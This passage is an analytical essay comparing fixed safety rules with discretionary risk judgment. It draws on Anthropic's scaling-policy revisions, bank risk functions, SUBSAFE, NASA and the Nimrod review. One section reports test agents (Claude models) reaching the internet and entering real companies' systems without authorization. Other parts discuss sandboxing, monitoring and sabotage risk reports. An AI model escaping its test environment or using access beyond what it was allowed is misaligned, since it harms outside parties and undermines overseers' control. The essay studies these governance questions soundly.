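A strict commitment can discourage candor. Suppose a firm that declares a threshold crossed must pause or buy expensive safeguards, at a cost of C. If its AI model has crossed the threshold and the firm does not declare it, the firm loses L. A firm that thinks the chance of a crossing is p expects to lose p × L by staying silent, so it declares only when p is greater than C/L.

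With C at 10 and L at 100, the firm declares a crossing once it thinks one is more than 10% likely. If the required response becomes demanding enough to raise C to 60, the firm waits until the chance is above 60%. A firm whose staff honestly put the chance at 65% can then avoid a pause by understating it by only five points, and tests as ambiguous as those for biological weapons leave plenty of room to do so.

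Reducing C makes it easier for a firm to be candid, but a milder response usually also protects less. Suppose the possible loss is 100. A strict response costs 60 and prevents all of it, while a mild one, such as publishing a report, costs 2 and prevents a tenth of it. The firm will choose the mild response over doing nothing when a tenth of the expected loss is more than 2, which happens when the chance of the loss is above 20%.

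| Chance of a crossing | Expected loss under the strict policy | Expected loss under the mild policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (firm stays silent) | 10 (firm stays silent) |
| 30% | 30 (firm stays silent) | 27 (firm declares) |
| 70% | 0 (firm declares and pauses) | 63 (firm declares and continues) |

Under the mild policy, the developer makes an honest declaration at 30%, but the danger hardly falls. At 70%, the policy loses nearly all the protection. Honest reporting might be worth more than the table shows if it led governments or other developers to act, as Anthropic hopes.

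The firm's loss from an accident, L, is also much smaller than the public's. If an accident would cost the firm 100 and everyone together 1,000, the public would want a response costing 60 whenever the chance of an accident was above 6%, but the firm would wait until it reached 60%. Neither fixed commitments nor discretion closes that gap, although a law that made the firm pay for more of the damage would narrow it.

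Anthropic's actions fit the model fairly well. It found ASL-3 manageable and adopted it while still unsure whether any model had crossed the threshold. Reaching another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, required a written case that the risks from a misaligned model were under control. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the danger of sabotage anyway, since writing one took little effort. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

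Hopkins argues that managers distort risk assessments when no fixed rule restrains them. Karnofsky's account suggests that a fixed commitment can also distort them, because somebody first has to decide whether the commitment applies. How much a model would help a bioterrorist is harder to measure than the distance to a trailer.

### The critics' case

Some of the harshest critics agree that the old policy could not have worked. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for debating AI safety, called it obviously unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he objects to what Anthropic gained from the promise while it lasted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Habryka as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer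 toward the Sirens.

When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". He now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Mowshowitz finds this hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the exchange. He believes many people relied on the promise in making important decisions.

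A promise to pause makes a difference only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic kept its promise while the required safeguards were affordable and withdrew it before expensive ones were required, so critics think the promise never restrained the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, said that as far as he could recall, every company that promised a costly safety measure for later had broken the promise when the time came, with one partial exception.

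Earlier evidence also supports this view. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger it had in mind was more likely to come from many people using a jailbreak than from theft. The argument is sensible, but the company made it just as the requirement was about to apply.

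The critics expect discretion to distort risk judgment more. Under version 3.0, safety depends on whether a developer can make a "strong argument", and Anthropic judges its own arguments. Mowshowitz, in his second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company can always convince itself its argument is strong if a release matters enough. He accepted Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to carry out catastrophic sabotage, mainly because the model was not capable enough. But he does not expect Anthropic to stop believing such arguments at the same point he would. He adds that nothing in the policy automatically blocks a release, and worries that a company with no commitment to pause will not maintain its ability to do so.

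Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows too gradually for any single moment to cause alarm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later raised related concerns about vague thresholds and weak oversight.

One objection to Karnofsky's position draws on his own evidence. If Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure a model's abilities honestly when a pause is at stake, it is hard to see why it should trust itself with more discretion. The same people, under the same commercial pressure, will write the risk reports. Karnofsky answers that people can be more honest in a report whose conclusions don't require any action. This is partly right, but a report admitting high risk would still alarm customers, investors and regulators, which gives its writers a reason to understate the risk.

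Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes more than Karnofsky does. He says that he and many colleagues showed poor judgment in making the early commitments sound firmer than they were. But he thinks the first version encouraged outsiders to ask only whether Anthropic was keeping its promises, not whether the promises did any good.

### A mixed verdict from two GovAI researchers

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than GovAI, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They are less worried about the loss than others are because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

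In their view, Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little to the danger from other developers' models, even if they added a lot. They prefer the open change. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that no other leading developer explains in such a structured way why it goes ahead with its models, including internal ones.

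Their main reservations are that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also point out that Anthropic could have kept more unconditional commitments without giving up much. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's projects, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a set level of ability. Promises like these would avoid much of the problem Karnofsky describes, because a company can check whether it has kept them without estimating a small chance of catastrophe.

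They think Anthropic's own reasoning also obliges it to push harder for regulation. If being careful alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, only a rule that binds all of them will help. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps the company has taken toward them.

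### What Anthropic did with its discretion

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July 2026. Two of the revisions concerned the threshold for automated research, which version 3.0 defined as a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace at which AI improves, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In version 3.4, in July, it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools. For example, if research would have slowed to half its former pace without those tools, and the tools doubled it, the pace would be unchanged and the model would not have crossed the threshold.

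Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of a dramatic self-reinforcing acceleration and "has proven difficult to operationalize". This supports Karnofsky's claim that nobody can draw such lines well in advance. But both revisions ruled out readings under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner, and Anthropic made them while its models were getting closer to it. A critic who expected motivated reasoning would have predicted revisions like these.

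Version 3.2 strengthened oversight somewhat. Since then, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. But version 3.4 narrowed access inside the company. Anthropic previously had to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, and now has to show it to at least 200 employees.

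By April, Anthropic had launched the experimental security projects promised in its Roadmap. It also aimed, by January 1, 2027, to find jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on October 6, 2026, after building an automated system and comparing its results with the outsiders' results. Evidently, a goal can get difficult work done without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach and judged the result itself. A goal that conflicts with a planned release would be a fairer test.

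Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos came closer to such a test, because version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks and nothing in its table required the delay. The delay is the best evidence that discretion can lead to caution, although Anthropic's reputation would have suffered badly if criminals had used the model to break into computers.

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If Anthropic was admitting that a model had reached a threshold, the statement would support Karnofsky's prediction that milder consequences make a company more candid, especially since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

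### Tests that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing got into computer systems outside the test. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet when they were not supposed to and entered real companies' systems without authorization, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*.

The thresholds in force drew little attention to this hazard. The closest one in version 3.0 concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and breaking into an ordinary company's network falls far short of that. The old policy would hardly have done better. It listed cyberattacks only as an ability Anthropic was still assessing. Its first version had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but in 2024 Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint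 that led only to further tests and preparation. Even the original threshold would have triggered safeguards designed mainly to prevent theft and misuse rather than to contain the model.

The risk reports covered containment better than the thresholds did. Mowshowitz's summary of the first report, from February, lists sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and automatic monitoring among Anthropic's protections. So Anthropic had thought about containment months before it disclosed the incidents, though mainly as a defense against a model that plots against the company. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on sandboxing and monitoring during training and evaluations.

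In the terms used for the earlier disasters, these incidents look most like a missing rule or a failure to carry out a known precaution. There is no sign that work on the thresholds distracted anyone from the test environments, and the new discretion did not prevent the incidents either. They might have been prevented by a fixed rule requiring someone to confirm before each test that the machine could not reach the internet, unless the test required it. An engineer can check this in a few minutes by trying to open an outside web page. Since a failed check would delay only one test, she would have little reason to argue that the connection did not break the rule.

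## Which organizational designs keep risk judgment alive

A rule to check for an internet connection before each test helps only after someone has recognized the connection as a hazard. Organizations have tried several designs to keep people looking for hazards that no rule covers. All of them can fail, and few have much evidence that they work.

### A risk function with its own standing

When Tony Hayward became chief executive of BP in 2007, he promised to make safety his top priority. His new rules required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking and banned texting while driving. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) uses the story to illustrate the common mistake of treating risk management as a matter of writing rules and making everyone follow them.

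Kaplan and Mikes think rules work well for preventable risks, such as bribery or a breakdown in routine work, which bring a company no benefit. Rules work badly for risks that a company takes on purpose, as a bank does when it lends, and for risks from outside, such as earthquakes. Managers have to discuss those risks openly, but they tend not to, because people overrate their own forecasts and groups go along with a plan. Kaplan and Mikes therefore want most companies to have a separate risk function that reports directly to top management.

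A single activity can need both approaches. Kaplan and Mikes class deepwater drilling as a risk BP chose to take, and they doubt that rules can make a disaster like the Deepwater Horizon less likely. But an ordinary rule, such as a written standard for passing the pressure test, might have stopped the crew from going ahead.

Their best example of a strong risk function is at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds spacecraft for NASA. A board of independent technical experts meets once or twice a year to challenge each project's design. "We tear each other apart," one member said. The board also decides how much money and time a project must hold in reserve. A simple extension of an earlier mission might need 10% to 20% extra, while a component that has never worked even on Earth might need 50% to 75%, or $10 million to $15 million for a new $20 million instrument. JPL has postponed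 or canceled projects that could not afford the reserve, so the board's doubts affect projects even when the engineers remain unconvinced.

At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, employees vote anonymously on how likely and how serious each risk is, and the company gives funding priority to projects that reduce the largest risks. Managers who want funding therefore have a reason to reveal risks instead of hiding them. They also have a reason to exaggerate them, but technical experts question their figures.

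Kaplan and Mikes chose these cases from ten years of field research and did not compare them with similar organizations that lacked such a function. JPMorgan Chase's private bank placed risk managers beside its investment managers, and Kaplan and Mikes also praised the company for coming through the 2008 crisis well. Their article appeared in June 2012, a month after the company disclosed trading losses in its London office that eventually exceeded $6 billion. US Senate investigators later found that the office had breached its risk limits more than 300 times in four months. Kaplan and Mikes had warned that risk managers who work beside traders may "go native" and start helping make deals instead of questioning them.

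A risk function can also become a second compliance function. Mikes found in *Chief Risk Officers at Crunch Time* (2008) that new regulations had greatly expanded the duties of bank risk departments, including building models to measure risk across the firm. In *From counting risk to making risk count* (2011), she studied two banks in detail and conducted another 53 interviews with risk staff at five others. Some risk functions focused on measurement, while others distrusted the numbers and gave top managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging risks, which is closer to risk judgment.

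### Whether stronger risk functions made banks safer

The best statistical evidence comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied 72 large, publicly listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts into an index of how strong and independent the risk function was:

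- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The index measures more than job titles, which matters because every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. In 69% of the yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had experience in finance.

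Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk of large losses by the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days each year. This fall averaged 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, the fall was about 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points smaller the next year, depending on the method. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it.

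The link between powerful risk officers and lower risk held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, so permanent differences in caution between banks cannot explain it. A bank that became frightened might still have cut its risks and promoted its risk officer at the same time. Further tests suggested that this could not explain the whole link, but the researchers admit that it is very difficult to separate this from the risk officer's own effect. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks afterwards, so bad experience alone does not seem to produce a better design.

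Regulators can apparently prompt some of these improvements. *Risk governance*, another study of American banks, found better performance at banks whose boards, after regulators intervened, adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that many banks appointed chief risk officers when regulators tried to control risk-taking, and that these banks' holdings of new, complex derivatives then rose sharply. The researchers suggest that the officers favored derivatives because they wanted to maximize returns for a given level of risk. According to an American Sociological Association press release, Pernell thinks the officers saw safety margins as wasteful, and that other managers may have become less careful once someone else was in charge of risk.

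Both studies can be right. A bank can appoint a chief risk officer to satisfy its supervisors without giving the officer any power, and a powerful officer can push a bank closer to its risk limits. Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures an officer's power but not what the officer wanted to do with it.

### An authority that does not answer for the schedule

On April 10, 1963, the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Earlier ultrasonic tests had found possible problems in about 14% of the joints tested, but the Navy had decided that most of them did not need repair.

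Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts that keep water out of a submarine and bring it back to the surface if it floods. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule but can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office checks that the work meets the requirements. If the record of a required weld test is missing, the Navy does not assume the weld is good.

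In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The comparison exaggerates the program's effect, since many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats. Only three of the 16 came after the Second World War, and of those, one followed a battery explosion and another a collision, which SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent. Even so, the record over more than 60 years is impressive, and the Navy achieved it while requiring a great deal of paperwork.

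The program depends on honest evidence. According to the Associated Press (2021), a metallurgist at a foundry that made castings for submarine hulls falsified strength test results for decades. She told investigators she sometimes did this because she thought it was "stupid" to test the steel at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. The Navy's offices were independent of one another, but they all relied on her figures.

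SUBSAFE became a model for NASA after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had hit a wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the possible damage, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual requirement was to prove it safe. The board recommended a technical authority that would decide on every exception to the technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

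NASA tested its new arrangements in 2006, when its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, reasoning that the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that does not show who was right, because a launch with a 2% chance of disaster would still end well 98 times in 100.

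The authorities could not stop the launch once Griffin had decided, and he was responsible for the schedule. But they had recorded their objection before the launch, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk. In the Columbia case, by contrast, no one who heard the engineers' worries treated them as a reason to act.

### Shorter arguments, written with the people who use the equipment

Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod loss recommended replacing long safety cases with "Risk Cases". In a 2017 speech, he summarized the principles behind them with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Each type of aircraft would have a single short Risk Case, backed by one list of its risks. The armed forces would write the Risk Case themselves, with crews and mechanics playing a major role.

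Involving employees in a safety case probably matters more than its length, since the Nimrod's mechanics knew about faults that its safety case missed. Haddon-Cave cites testimony from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, where senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

The name was changed too, because someone asked to write a safety case already knows the conclusion the reader wants. Haddon-Cave agreed with the University of York researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly that the document should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should list what still needs work.

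The ministry responded on December 16, 2009. According to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), it accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. It rejected the other four, including the proposal to rename the safety case. The ministry set up the Authority as an independent regulator in April 2010, and the Authority still uses the term "safety case."

The old problems persisted under the old name. Accepting Haddon-Cave's principles evidently had not changed how people wrote safety cases. In its manual, the Military Aviation Authority says that safety cases were all too often stores of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim. The teams that bought and supported the equipment often managed the safety cases, though Haddon-Cave had wanted operators to be more involved. According to its *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*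 (2019), the Authority commissioned research, which reported its findings in 2016, and then rewrote its rules.

Commodore Toy, a British military air safety regulator, warned colleagues not to be "seduced by the process of managing risk", according to Aerossurance's *Regulatory Reflections & Resisting the Seduction of the Risk Management Process*. He pointed out that measuring a risk is easier than engineering a solution. People could make this mistake with a five-page Risk Case as well as a five-hundred-page one, by rating a fire hazard accurately but leaving the hot pipe where it was.

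Nobody has shown that shorter safety cases prevent accidents. *Safety Cases* (2020) examines what evidence would show that any safety case is effective, and how to judge that evidence. An organization could begin by giving some teams a short format and others a long one, planting the same errors in both, and counting how many errors reviewers find in each.

### Looking for reasons the argument is wrong

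People who write a safety case spend months finding evidence that supports it. Kelly, whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave recommends, says a safety case needs both a writer and someone else with the skill to challenge its assumptions, and that the challenger is often missing.

An organization can require a search for flaws by asking planners to record their doubts, appointing a *red team* to attack the plan, or giving employees a way to send an objection past their own manager. Each of these gives people who would normally have to volunteer their doubts a duty to express them, or at least a safe way to do so.

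Risk judgment matters most for hazards that nobody has seen before. *Novel Risks* (Kaplan and Leonard, 2020) argues that such risks make routine risk management ineffective and can mislead managers into thinking they have dealt with the danger. A list of known hazards may then reassure managers because it includes every hazard they know about.

A search for bad news can rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the plan it is meant to test. Before the 2008 crisis, banks tested how they would cope with a severe shock to the housing market, but many assumed that, at worst, American house prices would stop rising for a while. Kaplan and Mikes write that very few companies thought to test what would happen if prices fell. The people who designed the tests had extrapolated from decades without a general decline.

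Assigning someone to object may also be a poor substitute for finding someone who disagrees. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when a member held a minority view than when a member was assigned to argue for one. The groups discussed an invented problem in a laboratory, so the result may not apply to engineers who have worked on a spacecraft for five years, but the finding still supports choosing reviewers who have doubted similar projects.

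Dissent channels are easy to set up but hard to use, because an employee who objects must still work with the people she has accused of being wrong. A lack of objections is therefore weak evidence that employees have no concerns, and a company has to test whether the channel works, as Soltes did with hotlines.

### Removing rules that no longer serve a purpose

Removing useless rules should free up time that people could spend on hazards, and may make the remaining rules more credible. People who think a requirement is pointless are more likely to cheat if they have no honest way to challenge it. This does not excuse the metallurgist who falsified her tests, but explaining to her why the cold test was required might have been as useful as dropping it.

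Britain made a much larger change after 1970, when a committee under Lord Robens reviewed its safety laws. According to the Military Aviation Authority, those laws were a patchwork of rules for particular industries, which officials had usually written after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 began to replace them with general duties. Deaths of employees at work fell by roughly three-quarters over the next three decades. Coal mining and heavy industry also declined in those years, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the fall the new law caused.

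The best trials of removing rules are still the ones in Australian supermarkets and on the infrastructure project that dropped its Take 5 cards. They found no clear harm from removing company paperwork but were too small to detect an effect on rare disasters. A company can reasonably drop a duplicate induction and watch what happens, but it can't test blowout preventer inspections that way, because they will look unnecessary on every rig that has never had a blowout.

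An organization could reduce that danger by recording, beside each rule, the hazard it addresses, the person responsible for it and a date for reconsidering it. On that date, someone would have to justify keeping the rule, so that it would not survive merely because it is hard to remove. Rules against rare disasters would need a different test, such as asking an engineer what else would prevent the accident.

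Anthropic's policy shows why a rule's purpose needs separate attention. The first version called for tests with a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model should show warning signs well before the company scaled up enough to make it dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in 2024, it found that tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer. It explained that no current technique could predict the buffer with confidence, and revised the policy to say so. It was sensible to stop requiring a number that nobody could reliably predict, but getting a warning before a model became dangerous remained just as important.

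### Telling people whether their reports were used

If a bank analyst got feedback on her reports, she might learn that investigators used the one about a shell company and ignored the ones about restaurants, and she might change what she looks for. She would also have less reason to see a report as a form that protects the bank.

American aviation has had a system like this since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and controllers send confidential reports of dangerous situations to NASA rather than to the FAA, which enforces the rules. The FAA generally does not penalize people for unintentional violations they report within ten days. NASA removes the names, alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes examples in a monthly newsletter, so people who file reports can see that somebody reads them. The system's long life shows that people will report under these conditions, but not how many accidents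 the reports prevented. Because people choose what to report, the reports also can't be used to measure how common the problems are.

Investigators could give banks better feedback without reviewing every SAR. Suppose a bank files 20,000 reports a year and investigators grade 200 of them, chosen at random. If 20 are useful, the bank can estimate that about 10% of all its reports are useful, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Investigators would need to regrade some reports later, since a report may become useful when a new case begins. The bank might also learn to write for the grading, so investigators would need to change their grading questions from time to time.

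Organizations can also get feedback on their decisions. Anthropic now requires its risk reports to include a discussion of whether certain earlier decisions to use powerful models internally still seem reasonable given new information. That could help the company learn where its judgment tends to fail. However, the reviewers may have made the original decisions themselves, and a careless decision can seem wise if it happened to turn out well.

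### What outside reviewers may judge at AI developers

By late 2026, AI developers had adopted several new forms of oversight. Some let reviewers judge whether the safety measures are adequate, while others let them check only whether the company followed its procedures. An auditor limited to checking whether a company followed its policy cannot object that the policy left something out.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer may judge | Main limit |
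|---|---|---|
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Adequacy of the evidence and reasoning | The reviewer advises and cannot block a release |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Adherence to its main procedures | The review does not focus on substantive outcomes |
| Approval by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Adequacy of a report's case for going ahead | Approval is necessary only when comparisons with other developers play a major role |
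| Evaluators embedded in a company | Adequacy, if they can choose what to examine | Companies volunteered for this and can influence the terms |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Probably adherence, if the developer's own framework is the standard | Most of the law's requirements begin in 2028 |
| California's registry of auditors | Neither, since a registry only identifies auditors | Registration does not decide what an auditor may ask |

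Anthropic's outside review is the most detailed of these. Under version 3.4 of its policy, reviewers say whether a risk report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also assess whether Anthropic was right to remove information from the public version. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company wants to avoid those whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on work with Anthropic and similar companies. It asks for a public report within 30 days and promises not to restrict criticism except to protect confidential information.

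These terms allow candid criticism, but it may arrive late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first, then share it with the board and the Trust. The reviewer gets it within a week of that. Anthropic says it will try to move toward completing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report. Not every new model comes with a risk report, so a release can easily come before the outside criticism. So far, the policy requires outside review in only a few circumstances.

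The Responsible Scaling Officer has some of the powers that the Columbia board wanted for NASA's technical authority, including a role in approving releases. But the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, who has to consider revenue and competitors. The officer also interprets the policy and handles reports of violations. Employees can take violations to other people, including an executive who does not report to the officer, and the company's board gets an update every quarter.

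Those reporting channels are for suspected violations of the policy. An employee worried about a hazard that the policy does not mention would need another route, such as commenting on a draft risk report. Under the policy, Anthropic will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and employees' comments go to the executives who approve the report. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

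In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Someone who works inside a company could notice a problem months before it appears in a report. But embedded evaluators might also adopt the outlook of the people they evaluate, like risk managers who sit beside traders. They would be more useful if they could choose their own tests, see a release decision before it was final and publish an objection without the company's permission.

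Illinois's audits could become more demanding if auditors used a standard that developers did not write. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. No arrangement in the table gives an outsider that power over all the leading developers.

### One release under two designs

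Suppose a developer plans to release a model that orders supplies for hospitals. Its safety framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An engineer runs a simulation in which 40 copies of the model, each working for a different hospital, read the same false news story about a saline shortage. Within a minute, every copy orders two months' supply, and the simulated wholesaler runs out. Each order is legal and looks prudent, but none of the framework's thresholds covers many copies making the same choice at once.

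In the first design, staff check the release against the framework. The model scores below every threshold, and a compliance officer confirms that the team ran all the required tests. The engineer's simulation was not required, so its result stays in her notes. She can't use the channel for reporting violations, because nobody has violated anything. A year later, an auditor finds that the developer followed its framework, and the hazard surfaces when real hospitals run short of saline.

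In the second design, the team runs the same tests but must also write a page on hazards outside the framework, with help from people who buy supplies for hospitals. The engineer puts her simulation on that page. Even if she had never run it, a pharmacist might have asked what would happen if every hospital did the same. A reviewer whose budget and bonus do not depend on the release date reads the page and holds the release. The team limits how much each copy can order without a person's approval, then repeats the simulation, which takes four days. If the chief executive wants to release the model without the limit, she must sign a statement saying why, and the reviewer's objection goes into the next public report. Six months later, the developer checks how often the limit stopped an order and tells the engineer and the pharmacist what it found.

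The hazard can still go unnoticed under the second design if everyone tests one copy at a time and no pharmacist thinks to ask. The entry on the page would then be "none identified", and after twenty releases with that entry, the reviewer might stop reading the page.
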